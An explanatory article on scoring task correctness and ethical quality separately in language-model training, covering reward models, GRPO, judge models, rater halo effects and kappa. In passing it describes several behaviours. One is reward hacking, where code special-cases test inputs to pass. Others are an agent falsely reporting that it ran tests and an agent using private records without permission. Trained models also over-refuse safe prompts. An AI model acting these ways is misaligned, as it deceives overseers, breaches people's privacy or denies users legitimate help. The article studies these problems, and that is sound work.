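# Scoring Task Correctness and Ethical Quality Separately When Training Language Models

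## How language models are trained on scores

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the response ends. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to respond the way people want. Much of this later training uses scores. The model produces responses, a person or program grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

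A grade can measure task correctness, which is how far a response achieves what the task required. It can also measure ethical quality, which is how morally acceptable the response and the way the model produced it are by some stated standard. A letter to an insurance company, for example, can be well argued and still contain a lie. Often one number covers both. Scoring them separately means collecting a number for each and keeping the two apart up to some named point in training. Whether that helps people oversee a model or just gives the model more to exploit depends a great deal on how training uses the scores.

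### From a score to a change in the model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. In pre-training, the model learns from documents, which amounted to more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate answers from experts. The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on scores, which are called "rewards".

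In each round of reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a prompt, which differ because it picks tokens at random. Each response gets a score. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make better-scoring responses more probable and worse-scoring ones less probable. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so in practice the algorithm raises the probability of every token in a good response. The process then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

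At this stage, developers can shape the model's behavior only through the score. They do not have to show the model a correct answer.

### Where the scores come from

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare responses. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The rater prefers the apology, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

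Raters can also rank a larger batch of responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) attributes to OpenAI a procedure in which raters rank four to nine responses from best to worst. The developers then split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 comparisons from four responses and 36 from nine.

A training run can involve millions of responses, too many for people to grade. Developers therefore use the comparisons to build a reward model, which scores new responses in the raters' place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual method, which is to replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single number.

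But the raters never supplied numbers, only choices. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the apology scores 2 and the brush-off scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick the apology. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap matters. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73.

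Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the apology's score is 1 higher than the brush-off's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose the apology and 1.31 when the rater chose the brush-off. Choices that contradict the current scores therefore change the model most.

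The formula allows for inconsistent raters. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person perceives each response's true reward plus random noise, and picks the response whose perceived reward is higher at that moment. This treats disagreement as random variation around one common scale, which is reasonable for tired or hurried raters but much less so for raters who care about different things.

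When a task has an answer key, developers can train models without a reward model. They can instead use a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program computes by checking the response, for example against a known answer or a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a general shift towards such rewards in recent years. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train a model called R1-Zero. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule-based check compared it with the known result. For contest programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. The model had no worked solutions to imitate during this training, but its accuracy on a 2024 competition mathematics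 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of 512 responses each.

A bare score can teach a model a great deal if it measures the right thing, but what it measures may be narrow. A program that passes every test gets a full score even if it also copies users' passwords into a log file.

Test suites don't work for essays, advice and conversation, so developers can use a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) prompts the model to "act as an impartial judge" and give a score from 0 to 10. A judge can also grade with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

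Judge models can also replace the human raters in pairwise comparison. To build the training data for its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times and shuffled which response appeared as A and which as B, because judges can favour a position regardless of the response in it. It then averaged the four judgments and kept only the pairs with a clear difference, 66,000 in total. These precautions are sensible because a judge's score is another model's opinion and can depend on details unrelated to quality.

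Training runs mix these sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists a mathematics checker that returns 1 or 0, test suites for code, functions that check whether a response follows the constraints in the prompt, and a judge model that scores chat responses between 0 and 1. The judge sometimes has a reference answer to compare the response against.

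### Group-relative training

A score of 0.8 might be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. The older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network of about the same size as the language model to predict the expected score, which takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that takes less, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the scores of the model's other responses to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question, and R1-Zero used 16.

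The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of responses in the group and $r_i$ is the score of response $i$. The divisor is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how spread out they are. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean.

For example, a model writes four programs for a programming task with ten tests, and each program's score is the fraction of tests it passes. The four scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.316.

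| Program | Tests passed | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update, and its size sets the strength. Programs 1 and 2 become more likely, and programs 3 and 4 less likely. Program 3 was partly right, but it becomes less likely because it scored below the group's average. As Wang and colleagues note, the same advantage applies to every token in a response, so the line that made program 1 work and the pointless comment at the top both get +1.26. With only one score for the whole response, GRPO can't reinforce some parts and discourage others.

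Dividing by the spread can penalize a small failure more than a large one. Suppose that on an easier task three programs pass all ten tests and the fourth passes nine. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation only 0.043, so the program with one failure gets an advantage of −1.73, which is lower than program 4 received for failing eight tests. The Olmo 3 team dropped the division for this reason, calling the effect a difficulty bias. Without the division, the advantages are −0.075 for one failure and −0.4 for eight, which is the order most people would expect.

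If every response in the group gets the same score, none is above or below average, so every advantage is zero. Olmo 3 discards such groups. This makes sense when correctness is the only score, but it leaves out other differences between responses. If four programs pass all ten tests and one program leaks passwords, all four get the same score and the model learns nothing from the difference.

### Reward hacking

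Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what developers meant the score to measure. In the programming task, a program could check whether its input matches one of the ten test inputs and, if so, print the expected output. It would pass every test without solving the problem. GRPO would give it the same +1.26 as program 1, since the two have the same score. If such a program turns up among the samples and scores higher than the genuine attempts, the update makes programs like it more common, even if the model had no intention to cheat.

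Learned reward models also have weaknesses. DeepSeek observed that as training raised the score from its helpfulness reward model, performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, but its published plot shows only the two trends, not their cause. The reward model had learned only from questions outside mathematics and code, so part of the decline may have occurred because the score didn't measure programming skill. DeepSeek limited its preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, and it did not use learned reward models for mathematics or code.

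### What one preference leaves out

In the example of the student's email, the rater may have preferred the apology because it was kinder to the professor or because it was more likely to get the student an extension. Zeng and colleagues attribute the choice to politeness and professionalism. That is plausible, but it is their own commentary, since the preference data does not record reasons.

For this pair the omission does little harm, because the apology is better both as advice and as conduct. It causes trouble when the two standards favour different responses, for example when response A is more accurate and response B more decent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, which includes the standard the rater had in mind. Suppose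 that 60 of 100 raters judge by accuracy and pick A, while 40 judge by decency and pick B. Bradley-Terry turns this split into a gap of 0.41 in A's favour. If all 100 instead judged by accuracy alone and found A slightly better, so that 60 of them picked it, the reward model would receive the same data and the gap would again be 0.41.

The scores also don't reflect how strongly raters feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when preferences depend on hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A rater who finds B a little vague and a rater who finds A appalling cast one vote each, so 60 mild preferences about accuracy outweigh 40 strong objections about conduct. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any response, so a real reward model will follow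 the rule only roughly, but more data won't recover the lost information.

People's preferences may track the qualities they are assumed to reflect only loosely. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of medical answers, made by more than 700 clinicians who also rated accuracy and harmlessness separately. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than those ratings did. The model clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed in about 18% of ratings for accuracy and about 18% for harmlessness. DeepSeek-Chat, two places lower, failed in 3% of ratings for accuracy and 5% for harmlessness. These figures don't show which model is safer, because not every model faced the same cases. The finding about what drove the choices is firmer, because each choice was between two answers to the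 same question.

Elhassan and colleagues could run this analysis only because the clinicians had given separate ratings. An ordinary preference dataset records only which response won, so a model trained on it cannot learn whether that response won by being more accurate or more decent.

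## What a correctness score and an ethics score each measure

Raters can score correctness and ethics separately only if they know what each score covers. The standard for task correctness must not mention right and wrong conduct. It might be a test suite for a program, or fidelity to the original for a translation. Developers also have to state the standard for ethical quality, because people disagree about morality and can't check or dispute a score without knowing what it was based on.

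Both scores apply to a response, not to the model that produced it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (the capacity to produce them for the right reasons). An ethics score as defined here measures performance, so a model can earn a high one by luck or by imitating good behaviour.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness, safety and honesty

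Training data usually uses the terms "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" instead of "correct" and "ethical". These terms come from a 2021 proposal that a model should have all three qualities. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) summarizes helpfulness as the capacity to perform a task or answer a question, and honesty as factual accuracy and truthfulness. It describes harmlessness only as covering "a range of considerations".

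Helpfulness is close to task correctness but usually broader, since raters also reward thoroughness and a pleasant manner. Harmlessness covers only part of ethical quality. Random punctuation is harmless but has no ethical merit, and a broken promise can be wrong even if nobody suffers from it. "Safety" often means harmlessness, and researchers often measure it by counting refusals. Honesty belongs partly to each score because it involves both being accurate and not deceiving people. A wrong date can be an innocent mistake, and a sales pitch can deceive people using only carefully chosen true statements.

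### The contact list

Suppose a company asks an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as a web browser, to compile a contact list of the independent pharmacists in a city. The agent can also open a database of private records, which the pharmacists supplied for another purpose. Four responses are possible, each scored as (correct, acceptable):

| Response | What the agent did | Correct | Acceptable |
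|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compiled an accurate list from public data | 1 | 1 |
| B | Compiled an accurate list from private records, without permission | 1 | 0 |
| C | Respected privacy but got the list wrong | 0 | 1 |
| D | Used private records and still got the list wrong | 0 | 0 |

Real scores can take values in between, but ones and zeros keep the example simple.

A and B may return identical lists. A rater who sees only the list can't tell A from B, so the ethics score must be based on a record of what the agent did. If training uses the correctness score alone, A and B both get a group-relative advantage of +1 and C and D both get −1. The update then reinforces the use of private records as much as honest searching.

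### Hard cases

Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's phone and the model gives instructions that work. This response scores (1,0), the same as B. It counts as correct even though a good assistant would have declined, because marking it incorrect would move the ethical judgment into the correctness score. The scores would then no longer show that the model can give working instructions.

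Refusing that request scores (0,1), because the model did not do the task and was right not to. Refusing a harmless request also gets 0 for correctness, but its ethics score depends on the standard. If the standard is only that the response does no harm, every refusal passes. If it also requires equal treatment, a model that answers a question about one religion and refuses the same question about another should fail.

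Medical errors are harder to score. If a model recommends ten times the right dose for a child, the answer is incorrect, but the mistake may not be a moral failing. We usually distinguish a doctor who took care and was wrong from one who never looked at the chart. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the capacity to judge moral considerations from moral agency, which includes bearing responsibility for one's conduct. Raters can score how much care a model took without settling whether it has moral agency or can deserve blame. A workable rule is to lower the ethics score only if the model took less care than the stakes required, for example by ignoring an available patient record or presenting a guess as certain. If raters instead lower it for every dangerous error, the ethics score becomes a second correctness score on medical tasks.

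An agent can also do good work and lie about it. Suppose it writes a working program and reports that it ran the tests, when its log shows that it ran none. If the task was only to write the program, the response is correct but the false report is an ethical failure, so the response scores (1,0). If the user also asked the agent to run the tests, the response fails part of the task as well. If developers score honesty separately, they have fewer decisions to make about which score a false report should lower.

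The definitions work least well when the task is itself a moral question. A user might ask whether to report a colleague who falsified expenses to pay for medical treatment. Any standard for the right answer here depends on a view of right and wrong conduct. A correctness score can still measure whether the response addresses the question and describes the law accurately, but the ethics score covers the advice itself. If the user instead asks how a follower of Kant would analyse the case, a grader can check whether the answer is correct without agreeing with Kant.

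### Whether the two can be separated at all

The claim that correctness and ethical quality can be scored apart rests on four premises:

1. For most tasks, someone can state what counts as success without mentioning right and wrong conduct.
2. Someone can state what counts as acceptable conduct without mentioning whether the task succeeded.
3. Neither score determines the other, so all four combinations can occur.
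4. Graders can apply each standard without letting the other judgment influence them.

Moral questions are exceptions to premise 1, which is why it is limited to "most tasks". Careless errors are a difficult case for premise 2, because how much care a task calls for depends partly on the consequences of getting it wrong. The contact list is enough to establish premise 3, which requires only that the scores sometimes differ, even if they are correlated. Premise 4 is a claim about human raters and judge models, and only experiments can test it.

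Some philosophers would object to scoring correctness and ethics separately because they think facts and values are entangled. Hilary Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, supports this view with words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". A historian can call a king cruel as a plain description, but calling someone both a very cruel person and a good man makes no sense without further explanation.

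Putnam argues that "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description, "causes deep suffering", and a judgment that this is wrong, because the description covers the wrong cases. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia and were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a talented young person, so that the talent comes to nothing, may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain.

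The philosopher John McDowell made a more general argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, that "cruel" cannot be separated into a neutral description and an attitude. If it could, an outsider could learn to apply the word to exactly the right cases without understanding why anyone cares about cruelty, and McDowell holds that no outsider could do this.

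Putnam also argues that correctness depends on values. Scientists choose between theories partly for their coherence and simplicity, which he counts as values too. Correctness in many tasks also depends on values, since someone has to decide that a program should be readable or a summary should be short.

Philosophers dispute how much these arguments prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thick concept could have separate descriptive and evaluative parts even if no neutral description covers exactly the same cases. "Selfish" might mean "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", where the context determines which instances count. In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram rejects the distinction between facts and values but doubts that thick concepts refute it. Dall'Agnol accepts many of Putnam's criticisms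 but still finds reasons to draw the distinction.

Training can proceed before this debate is settled, because the two scores only need to be distinguishable in practice. Both can be value judgments, as long as they are made by different standards. Putnam's position allows this, because he objects to a dichotomy that sorts every statement into one of two categories but accepts distinctions where they are useful. Ordinary distinctions, he writes, "have ranges of application". For the contact list, a grader can check correctness by comparing the addresses with the pharmacies' websites and check ethics by searching the agent's log for private records, and the two checks can give different results.

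The objection still has some force when the task itself uses a thick word. If a manager asks for a fair reference for a former employee, fairness is both part of the task and a moral quality. Developers need to decide in advance which score should include it, or raters may count it twice. If McDowell is right, no checklist in neutral language will fully capture "cruel" or "exploitative", so whoever grades for those qualities has to understand them.

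### Scoring by prompt and scoring by response

Developers can use a correctness score and an ethics score in the same training run without giving both to the same response. In scoring by prompt, the kind of prompt determines which score a response gets. For example, a mathematics answer gets a correctness score, and an answer to a dangerous request gets a safety score. In scoring by response, every response gets both a correctness score and an ethics score.

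Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, score responses differently depending on the prompt. They train on mathematics, safety and moral reasoning, with separate checks for each. For moral reasoning, they pair clear-cut scenarios, whose answers a rule can check, with open-ended dilemmas that call for a justification. They use performance on the checkable prompts as a reference point for the open-ended ones, where scores are noisier and easier to exploit.

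This lets developers use the most reliable check available for each kind of prompt. But misconduct can happen on any kind of prompt. A request for a contact list looks like ordinary office work, so responses to it would probably get only a correctness score, and B would score as well as A.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of criteria. Some measure helpfulness, meaning whether the response helps the person find a way forward, and others measure harmlessness, meaning whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice. A judge model applies all the criteria to the same text, which is the reasoning a model produces before its answer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were almost equal on harmlessness, satisfying 84.6% and 82.5% of the criteria, but GPT-5 satisfied 67.6% of the helpfulness criteria and Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3%. Helpfulness with a dilemma is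 not quite the same as task correctness, but a developer who had collected only the harmlessness score would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

### The audit of the helpful-and-harmless dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022 and used to train more than 200 models, is probably the best-known example of scoring by prompt. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response, judging only by harm. The dataset labels the other response as preferred. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get more varied data, and the prompts ranged from violent crime to what one would write in alphabet soup.

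Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred responses from the harmless part and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were unhelpful because the model had misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they would have to have made a great many errors for most of the responses to be acceptable.

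The researchers also trained three small, older models on the data, chosen because they lacked extensive safety training. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe prompts. After training on the whole dataset, it refused 34% of the safe prompts and 61% of the unsafe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%, often in replies such as "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". Because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, some of the apparent gain in safety may come from counting confused replies as refusals.

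Refusal rates also varied by group. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts with the term "African American" and 20% of those with "older". Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate some groups with harm, since terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. When they removed every prompt that contained an identity term, GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. But those of another model, Pythia, rose slightly, from 16% to 17%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

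A separate correctness score would have helped with the alphabet soup, because a nonsensical reply to a harmless question would have scored low. But when a user asks for help with a crime, a thoughtful refusal and a string of punctuation both fail to do the task, so both get 0 for correctness. To tell them apart, the ethics standard has to cover whether the model recognized the problem and responded to it. The crowdworkers were told only to choose the worse response, and that comparison can't show whether either response was acceptable.

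### Standards for an ethics score

The most direct standard is a set of written rules, such as "do not use personal records without permission". A grader can point to the rule that B broke, and anyone who disagrees can argue about the rule. But rules miss cases their writers did not foresee, and the broader ones tend to rely on thick concepts. For example, a grader applying a rule against exploiting vulnerable people has to decide what counts as "exploiting".

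In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five approaches: commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The results were poor. On virtue ethics, imitation training raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 79%, but accuracy was only 56% after reinforcement learning. The reward models gave low scores even to well-reasoned answers, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to give generic answers because they scored higher. The reward models may also have learned something other than ethical quality. In the test of their accuracy, the preferred justification always came from Google's Gemini and the rejected one from Meta's Llama 2, so a reward model could pass by recognizing Gemini's style.

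Even a perfect score of this kind would measure agreement with one ethical theory, and ethical theories sometimes conflict. A utilitarian might accept response B if the list did some good and nobody suffered. A Kantian would probably object that the pharmacists never agreed to it. Developers who pick a theory therefore decide some disputed cases in advance.

Developers can avoid choosing an ethical theory by asking raters whether a response is acceptable. This is simple and keeps the score close to ordinary opinion, although raters often disagree. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize evaluations that test whether a model can predict a verdict, and object that the scenarios usually highlight the morally relevant features in advance. Nobody highlights those features for a working agent. In the contact list example, much of the ethical difficulty lies in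 noticing that the records are private.

The last candidate is the quality of moral reasoning, which MoReBench measures. For that benchmark, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The criteria cover, for example, whether the response identifies the people affected and explains how it weighs conflicting considerations. To check that the scores did not depend on which side a response took, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

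That neutrality is useful for dilemmas where reasonable people disagree, but it makes the score a poor test of conduct. An agent could reason carefully about privacy, conclude that the private records are worth using, and score about as well as one that concluded the opposite. A few criteria penalize harmful advice, but they make up only 8% of the total.

Scores for reasoning also depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the 11,450 criteria for MoReBench's 500 public scenarios. They used one language model to find criteria tied too closely to a single line of argument and another to review the rewrites. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores understated the models' ability. This is plausible because the rewrites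 followed the benchmark's own instructions, but more general criteria are easier to satisfy, which may explain part of the rise.

Good reasoning may not lead to good conduct. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the justifications that 13 models gave with the actions they chose, using a scale of moral development from psychology. Some models cited high-minded principles to justify actions that ranked much lower on the scale. For an agent with access to private records, it therefore makes sense to base the ethics score on its logged actions, and to score reasoning only on tasks where the user has asked for moral advice.

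## Whether raters can keep the two judgments apart, and how they disagree

People find it hard to judge one quality without letting another affect the result, as psychologists have known for about a century.

### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or their opinion of one quality, influences their ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. In the contact list example, a rater who disapproves of the agent's use of private records might rate the addresses as unreliable, even though they match the ones in response A.

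Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether one judgment affects another when people rate language model responses. They asked crowdworkers to check responses for ten kinds of error, and included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Changing the prompt makes a response irrelevant but doesn't change its factual accuracy. The crowdworkers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although they had been instructed to pass correct but irrelevant information on both counts. This suggests that instructing raters to keep two judgments apart is not enough.

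In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves:

| Style of response | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which had the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their own error rates are rough, but chance can't explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The models date from 2023. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of responses, which gave them little reason to look up every claim, and commercial labelling often has the same problem.

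A strong correlation between two ratings may be a sign of halo, but it can have other causes. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The definitions explain some of this. The guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023), on which the newer dataset drew, define a correct response as one that makes no mistakes and also "covers everything required in the instruction", which is most of what makes a response helpful. Raters did separate some qualities, since helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06. Whatever the cause, the correctness score added little information to the helpfulness score.

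HelpSteer2's raters flagged unsafe content instead of scoring it, so the dataset can't show how correctness and ethics ratings affect each other. Other studies offer some evidence that each judgment can influence the other. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images. In their comments, raters often gave poor image quality, distorted faces and mismatches between the prompt and the picture as reasons for concern, though these are mostly flaws in how well the image was made. Only 17% of the ratings came with comments, so the comments don't show how often this happened. Some of these raters may not have been confusing quality with harm, since a badly distorted face can upset people.

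Moral disapproval can also change what people take the facts to be. In an experiment that the psychologist Mark Alicke published in 1992, people read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They gave him a larger part in causing it if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar effect on judgments of intention, using a story about a company chairman who starts a programme for profit and doesn't care about its side effects. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Neither experiment involved grading a model's work, so the size of the effect in grading is uncertain. But anyone reading an agent's log faces the same sort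 of question, such as whether the agent's command or a faulty disk destroyed a file.

The simplest precaution is to have different people give the two scores and to show each of them only what they need. Someone checking the pharmacists' addresses doesn't have to know where the agent found them. Hosking and colleagues similarly barred participants from doing more than one type of rating. The restriction made sense because people who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. But developers then need twice as many raters.

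### Halo in judge models

Judge models also show halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of Brazil's national school exam. Good essays are often good in several ways, so simply correlating the five scores would exaggerate the halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from essay quality, competency difficulty and judge strictness, then measured how the differences between the actual and predicted scores correlated. These differences correlate if judges who score an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tend to score it higher than predicted for argument.

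By this measure the judge models averaged 0.26 and trained human raters 0.15, but the humans had scored different essays, in English, with different criteria. When Sunkavalli had the judge models score two sets of those English essays on the same traits as the humans, the result reversed. The median judge's halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that judge models have more halo than trained people, but treats the question as open. That caution is justified because Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first, and because the same human raters' halo had ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when calculated without the judge models.

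A common remedy is to ask for one criterion at a time, because a judge model that writes five scores in one reply produces the fifth with the first four already in its context. Sunkavalli tried separate requests with six of the cheaper judges. Halo fell for five of them, and the median across all six fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Reducing the halo effect doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive judge models on about 5,000 judgments with human labels, once with the whole rubric in each request and once with a single criterion per request. Individual accuracy figures changed, but the study's main conclusions did not. Those conclusions were about whether inexpensive classifiers could replace judge models, so this was only an indirect test of halo. Separate requests still seem worth making for a developer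 who wants just two scores, since they add only one request per response. However, they can't stop a confident tone from influencing the correctness score, because the tone is in the response itself.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raters who keep the two judgments apart can still disagree with each other about either one. The obvious measure is the share of items on which they agree, but two people who labelled everything at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

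$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa depends on how often they use each label:

| | Each marks 50 items unacceptable | Each marks 10 items unacceptable |
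|---|---|---|
| Both say unacceptable | 45 | 5 |
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second case, chance agreement is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.44. Although the raters agree 90% of the time, each found ten unacceptable items, and they had only five in common. If an ethics score is meant to find unacceptable responses, the lower figure better reflects how well the raters agree on them.

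Other researchers regard this behaviour as a defect. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports average agreement of 95% alongside a kappa that suggests only moderate agreement, and recommends publishing both figures with Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two cases in the table, AC1 is 0.80 and 0.88. Kappa and AC1 therefore rank the two pairs of raters differently, and comparing a kappa from one study with an AC1 from another is likely to mislead.

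By a widely used convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Fleiss's kappa is for more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales, where a disagreement between 0 and 4 should count for more than one between 0 and 1. The common quadratic version counts the larger disagreement 16 times as much.

### How much raters agree on each quality

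NVIDIA published weighted kappas for HelpSteer2 at three stages of its preparation:

| Quality | First collection | After better guidelines and quality control | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

At least three people rated each response, from a pool of about 1,000 in the US. Agreement on correctness rose from moderate to close to the "almost perfect" range. Some of the improvement was real, because the developers clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases. Much of the rest came from discarding ratings. When a response had five ratings, the developers kept the three that agreed most. They also removed raters who often disagreed with the others, and at the end they dropped about 10% of the samples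 because the raters still disagreed too much. About half of all the ratings were left out of the final dataset. The kappa of 0.79 therefore describes only the ratings that were kept, and a developer who hires new raters is unlikely to match it.

The average response scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. Nearly all responses were coherent, so the scores varied little, as in the second column of the example. This makes the low agreement figures for coherence less concerning than they seem.

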